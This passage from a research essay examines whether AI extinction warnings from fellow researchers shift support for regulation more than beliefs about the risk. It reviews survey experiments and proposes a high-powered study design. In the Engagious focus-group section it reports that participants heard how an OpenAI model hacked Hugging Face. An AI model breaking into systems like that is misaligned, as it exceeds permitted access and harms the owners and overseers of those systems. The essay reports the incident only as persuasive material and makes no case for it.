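But nobody can work out the odds of AI causing human extinction by counting past extinctions. Field cites estimates ranging from near zero (LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), although both AI researchers have access to much the same evidence. AI Impacts points out that differently worded questions produced similar medians, which suggests that the answers were not just an effect of wording, though they could still be inaccurate. Even people who agree that the risk is 5% may disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify it, which is a question of values. If audiences treat the subject as a matter of judgement, the model predicts that the public will mostly dismiss researchers' warnings as outsiders' opinions, while colleagues will hear them out and change their views on a different issue.

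Displacement therefore follows from the model only for colleagues, and only on the second reading. Field's results give some reason to think researchers treat the subject as a matter of judgement. Their views on how serious the risk is were strongly correlated with when they wanted powerful AI to arrive, as we would expect if both came from a general outlook. But evidence about the risk could also have shaped their wishes. Researchers could settle the point for a given audience by asking its members whether at least one of two experts who disagree about extinction must be mistaken.

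### How well do the two audiences fit?

| Condition | Machine-learning researchers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is a fellow member | Mostly met, though some see safety researchers as a separate camp | Mostly not met |
| Speaker's view is a minority view | Met for "extinction is likely", not for "the risk deserves concern" | The same |
| Audience disagrees | Met for a large share | Met for about a quarter if the warning is mild, and for many more if it is drastic |
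| Arguments seem strong | Disputed, with objections to speculation and extrapolation | Unclear |
| No threat to the group | Met by general warnings, doubtful for a halt, especially at AI companies | Mostly met, unless a pause seems to endanger the country |
| No derogation | Partly met | Doubtful, given distrust of the industry |
| Question of judgement | Arguable | Arguable |

The model fits the public poorly, mainly because the public doesn't share a group with the researchers. If the researchers' warnings affect public opinion, ordinary persuasion by experts is a simpler explanation. The model best fits a respected researcher who tells unconvinced colleagues that extinction is likely but doesn't ask them to give up their work. Such cases may be uncommon, because a person who expects AI to kill everyone will usually want the work to stop, and saying so makes colleagues less likely to listen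 leniently.

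## Do AI warnings change views on regulation more than views on extinction risk?

Suppose a machine-learning researcher publishes a warning that AI will probably wipe out humanity, and colleagues who find this far-fetched read it. If the leniency contract applies, their estimate of the chance of extinction should stay the same at first, but their support for regulating AI, or for another policy they connect with the danger, should rise. That support should rise more than if an outsider had written the same warning.

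Each part of the hypothesis rules out another explanation. If the colleagues' estimate of the risk rises too, the warning may simply have persuaded them. If an outsider's warning works equally well, leniency towards a colleague doesn't explain the effect. No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested the whole hypothesis. Several provide evidence on part of it, but almost all of them studied members of the public, who fit the model poorly.

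### What happens when people read warnings?

The largest of these experiments, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three studies, most of them American and the rest British. It tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same.

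The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, compared with the control group, on how capable people thought AI was of causing each kind of harm.

| Study and scale | Existential risks | Immediate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Study 3, from 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| Study 3, from 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +0.14 |

Both results from Study 1 remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but in Study 3 only the 0.25 result did. The headlines therefore changed the focal attitude, whereas displacement requires it to stay the same. If the effect on immediate risks is real, it looks like generalization.

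However, the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and someone may decide that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in one study and for a petition on responsible AI in another, but their main article reports results only for beliefs about AI's effects. The experiment doesn't test leniency, because the headlines didn't come from anyone in the reader's own group.

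Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* does report both outcomes. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's ratings of extinction risk the most and the hopeful one the least. In the control group, 2% called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, was significantly higher among readers of each of the three articles than in the control group, and highest among readers of the hopeful one.

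Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the predicted pattern, because the article that alarmed people least raised support for regulation most. But the three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation, and with about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.23 standard deviations or more. Johanna also found a simpler explanation. Readers of the hopeful article were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible, and people can come to support a policy because they think better of it, without seeing the danger differently. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and therefore urges caution about all the results.

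An experiment on jobs found the reverse of displacement. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. These forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs, but did not noticeably change their support for retraining, a basic income or other policies. Menon and Zhang asked about unemployment, not extinction, but their result shows that worry can rise without a noticeable increase in support for government action.

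*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction and then discussed objections with a moderator. The respondents' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

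None of the ten people who claimed expert knowledge of the arguments raised their estimate, and two lowered it. They are closer to the colleagues in the hypothesis, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and knowing the arguments about AI risk isn't the same as working in machine learning. The study also had no control group, and neither did *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. In its ten surveys of 50 Americans or Dutch people each, between 26% and 64% of participants showed more awareness of extinction risk after seeing a media item. Some answers would have gone up by chance the second time people were asked, and we can't tell how many without a control group.

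### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source directly. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one about AI's effect on the environment. The text was positive or negative, and came either from a scientist or from a journalist reporting on scientists' work. Combining the two sources, the negative text had these effects:

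| Outcome, on a scale from −100 to +100 | Change from the control group |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 |

The warnings changed the focal belief more than five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, preference for a fridge that uses AI. But with roughly 430 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between sources of 0.1 standard deviations. Most readers also wouldn't see either a scientist or a journalist as a fellow group member, so the comparison is better evidence about credibility than about leniency.

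The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to them.

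The two rounds used different scripts, so the incident may not have been the only reason for the change. But the result fits the model's distinction between opinion and fact. Conservatives could dismiss the executives' forecasts as outsiders' opinions, whereas the Hugging Face incident was a real event.

A warning that claims to speak for most researchers would test majority influence, which people have no reason to resist on the focal issue. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) draws on the gateway belief model, in which people learn that scientists agree, adjust their own beliefs and then support action. In two experiments, messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI with social benefits. The leniency contract applies only when readers know that most of the researcher's colleagues disagree with the warning.

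Field's experiment is still the only one with the right audience. It found no clear change on any belief, but it was too small to rule out the modest shifts that the hypothesis predicts.

### Does support for regulation follow fear of catastrophe?

Support for regulation is already high. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When the only choices were a ban on more powerful AI or no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 73% of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until scientists could show that advanced AI was safe. Both organizations campaign on AI safety, and the question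 about a ban left out options that many people would prefer.

These figures are much higher than the 27% of voters in Jain's poll who thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Even if all of those voters were among the 73% who wanted heavy regulation, another 46% of the public would want it without expecting extinction. This is only a rough guide, because the polls surveyed different people in different years. Engagious also found that participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that people who reject the 2023 statement on extinction might still support action to reduce risk from AI.

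People who are more afraid of AI tend to be more supportive of regulating it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and those nearer the risk end more strongly preferred regulation aimed at safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used American data from 2023 and found that perceived risk and trust both helped predict support for slowing or banning AI.

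But neither correlation is evidence of indirect change. People who distrust technology companies may both fear AI and want rules for it, without either opinion affecting the other. Wanting to restrain the industry may also make people more willing to believe that its products are dangerous.

Successful displacement might even weaken the correlation between thinking extinction is likely and supporting regulation. Imagine 100 people, of whom 30 think extinction is likely and 70 don't. Before a warning, 27 of the 30 (90%) and 42 of the 70 (60%) support regulation. The warning changes nobody's view of extinction, but it persuades another 7 of the 70 to support regulation. Total support rises from 69 to 76, while the gap between the two groups shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20. A poll taken afterwards would find a weaker correlation than before, even though the hypothesis was right.

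High support also makes a rise harder to detect. If 86% of people already want an off switch, a warning can persuade at most the remaining 14%. A policy that divides people more evenly would be a better test.

### Is regulation really an indirect target?

A more basic objection is that regulation follows too obviously from the warning. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone doesn't need a hidden attitude network to conclude that the government should do something. Many warnings also explicitly call for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's open letters demanded a pause and later a ban, and *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government support. By Mugny and Pérez's definition, indirect influence occurs only on issues that the message doesn't address, so people who support regulation after a message that calls for it are only agreeing with part of the message.

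Crano and Alvaro could reasonably reply that the link between two issues doesn't have to be hidden. Abortion and contraception were plainly connected, and the experiment on them helped inspire the model. A warning can also describe the danger without calling for regulation. If such a warning increased readers' support for regulation but not their estimate of extinction risk, and did so only when a colleague wrote it, the result would be hard to explain as ordinary persuasion.

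A change in views on regulation could still have causes other than leniency, though. A reader might think the warning wrong but favour regulation as a precaution, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Readers might also trust a colleague more than an outsider to know whether AI can be regulated at all. The objection is right about most real warnings, and even a carefully written warning would leave some doubt about whether leniency caused the change. Regulation matters most in practice, but an issue less obviously linked to extinction risk would be a better test of the theory.

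Researchers could look for such issues by applying Alvaro and Crano's 1997 methods to a list of 20 or 30 policies. For the best candidates, views on the policy would have a correlation of at least, say, 0.3 with beliefs about extinction, but few people would expect the two to change together. Bohner and colleagues had trouble finding issues like this, so few policies may qualify.

| Possible issue | Why it might be linked | Possible problem |
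|---|---|---|
| Limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous | Scientists may be unable to contain what they create | Warnings about AI often mention pandemics |
| Genetic changes to human embryos | The results may be impossible to reverse | Religious views may matter more |
| Legal protection for employees who report dangers | Companies may hide risks | Too obvious if the author has resigned in protest |
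| The energy use of data centres | It depends partly on one's general opinion of AI | People may notice the link |

There is already some experimental evidence on the last of these. Brodeur and colleagues' negative text was about energy and emissions, but it also lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on humanity, by about a third as much as their opinion of its effect on the environment. Their positive text, about using AI to save energy in buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". A warning about extinction might therefore affect opinions about data centres, although Dickel would caution that influence needn't be equally strong in both directions.

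If the audience is machine-learning researchers, Field's survey has already mapped some of the links. Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that humans could always switch them off. These beliefs are too close to the warning to be useful as related issues, because an argument that AI could cause extinction would normally try to refute them. Experts' views on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration had little connection with their other beliefs, so that question would make a good comparison. If opinions on it moved as much as opinions on a linked issue, the attitude network wouldn't explain the change.

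### Other reasons why only regulation might move

Even if an experiment found that warnings changed views on regulation more than views on extinction risk, the reason might be that a small change in someone's risk estimate can reverse their position on a law. Suppose someone thinks a law would remove a tenth of the risk, and supports it only if it would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 percentage point. If they put the chance at 8%, the law would remove 0.8 points, so they oppose it. If a warning raises their estimate by four points, to 12%, the law would remove 1.2 points, so they support it.

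Many surveys would miss those four points. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges, one of which ran from 5% to 20%, so this person would have given the same answer both times. The scale also mattered in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3, where the existential headlines moved answers by 6% of the length of the five-point scale but only 3% of the length of the ten-point scale. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarizes a survey of about 570 people, some of whom typed a number while others used a slider or buttons. The answer format affected both their estimates and how much those estimates changed.

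An experiment should therefore measure belief in several ways, including a question that can detect changes in small probabilities, such as "one chance in how many?" A person who goes from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 has doubled their estimate, but would move a 0-to-100 slider by only one point.

People may also keep their views on extinction risk because they don't like thinking about death. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the warning. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The study compared messages with each other, so it doesn't show that a warning about extinction has no effect.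 But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right about defensiveness, belief in extinction would stay the same whoever gave the warning. The main evidence for leniency would then be a difference between the effects of warnings from colleagues and those from outsiders.

### An experiment that could test the hypothesis

The participants would be machine-learning researchers who think extinction unlikely. Some would read a warning attributed to a fellow machine-learning researcher, and others would read the same warning attributed to an outsider, perhaps an insurance risk analyst with as many years of experience. Both writers would say that only a minority of their colleagues agree with them.

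One version of the warning would argue only that AI will probably cause extinction. The other would add a request for compulsory licences for the most powerful systems. Each version would be attributed to each of the two sources, making four groups, and a fifth group would read nothing. Everyone would answer questions in random order about extinction, licences, a less obviously linked issue and an unlinked one. They would also write down what they had been thinking and rate the author, so that the researchers could check for leniency.

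| Warning | Leniency contract predicts | Ordinary persuasion predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, no request | Extinction belief unchanged; more support for licences and the linked issue | Extinction belief and support for licences both rise |
| Colleague, with request | Extinction belief unchanged; support for licences now resists too, but the linked issue still moves | The same, with at least as much support for licences |
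| Outsider, no request | Little or no change | Similar to a colleague, if readers find the outsider as credible |
| Outsider, with request | Little or no change | Similar to a colleague, if readers find the outsider as credible |

The two theories predict different effects of asking for licences, so including the request helps test them. Under the leniency contract, the request makes licences part of the focal issue, so readers should resist changing their views on them. If only persuasion matters, a clear request should increase support for licences or make no difference.

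The effects would probably be small. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved beliefs by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale, or a little over 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation was about 1.2. If a warning has about that much pull and the link to licences has a strength of 0.5, support for licences should rise by about 0.1 standard deviations. The number of people needed to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups is:

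people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When d is 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. That would be enough to compare a colleague's warning with an outsider's. The registration for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment on AI and economic policy, lists 250 people per main group, which is enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations.

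Testing the prediction about the request takes a larger sample. The test is whether the colleague's advantage over the outsider is bigger without the request than with it, which means comparing two differences. Four averages contribute random error instead of two, so the required number doubles to about 3,140 people per cell. The four cells need 12,560 people, and a control group of 3,140 brings the total to 15,700.

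The researchers would also have to show that belief in extinction risk stayed the same. As with the 1997 experiments, a non-significant result can't show this. They could instead use an equivalence test, in which they first choose the largest change, in either direction, that they are willing to ignore. The data rule out a larger change if the 90% confidence interval for the change falls entirely within those limits.

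With limits of ±0.1 standard deviations, this takes about 1,710 people per group if the true change is zero. But those limits are too wide here, because the researchers could declare extinction beliefs unchanged when those beliefs had moved almost as much as support for licences. Limits of ±0.05 would be more convincing, but would take about 6,850 people per group. With 3,140 per group, the narrowest workable limits are about ±0.07.

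A smaller study could test whether support for licences rose more than belief in extinction risk did in the same people. If answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,570 people per group are enough to detect a gap of 0.1. Finding such a gap would show that views on regulation changed more, but not that belief in extinction risk stayed the same.

All participants would answer the questions again a month later. If rebalancing occurs, readers of the colleague's warning should by then think extinction more likely, especially those whose support for licences or the linked issue rose at first. If only 70% returned, the researchers would need to recruit about 22,400 people to end with 15,700.

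Recruiting 15,700 machine-learning researchers is probably impossible. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and at that rate the study would require 157,000 invitations. The 4,260 researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey would make five groups of 852, enough to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between sources or an interaction of 0.19.

Asking participants about the same issues some weeks beforehand would reduce the number needed, because the analysis could adjust for their initial views. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many people, or 1,600 per cell. That is still 8,000 researchers in total, and the earlier questions might make some of them wary.

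The full experiment would be more practical with a bigger in-group, such as the supporters of a political party. Conservative voters who think extinction unlikely could read a warning from a minority of either fellow conservatives or liberals. Hoes and Gilardi's study, with 10,800 participants, suggests that online panels can supply a large enough sample. The result would show whether the leniency contract can work when the subject is AI, but testing whether it works for insider warnings would still require a smaller study within the AI field.
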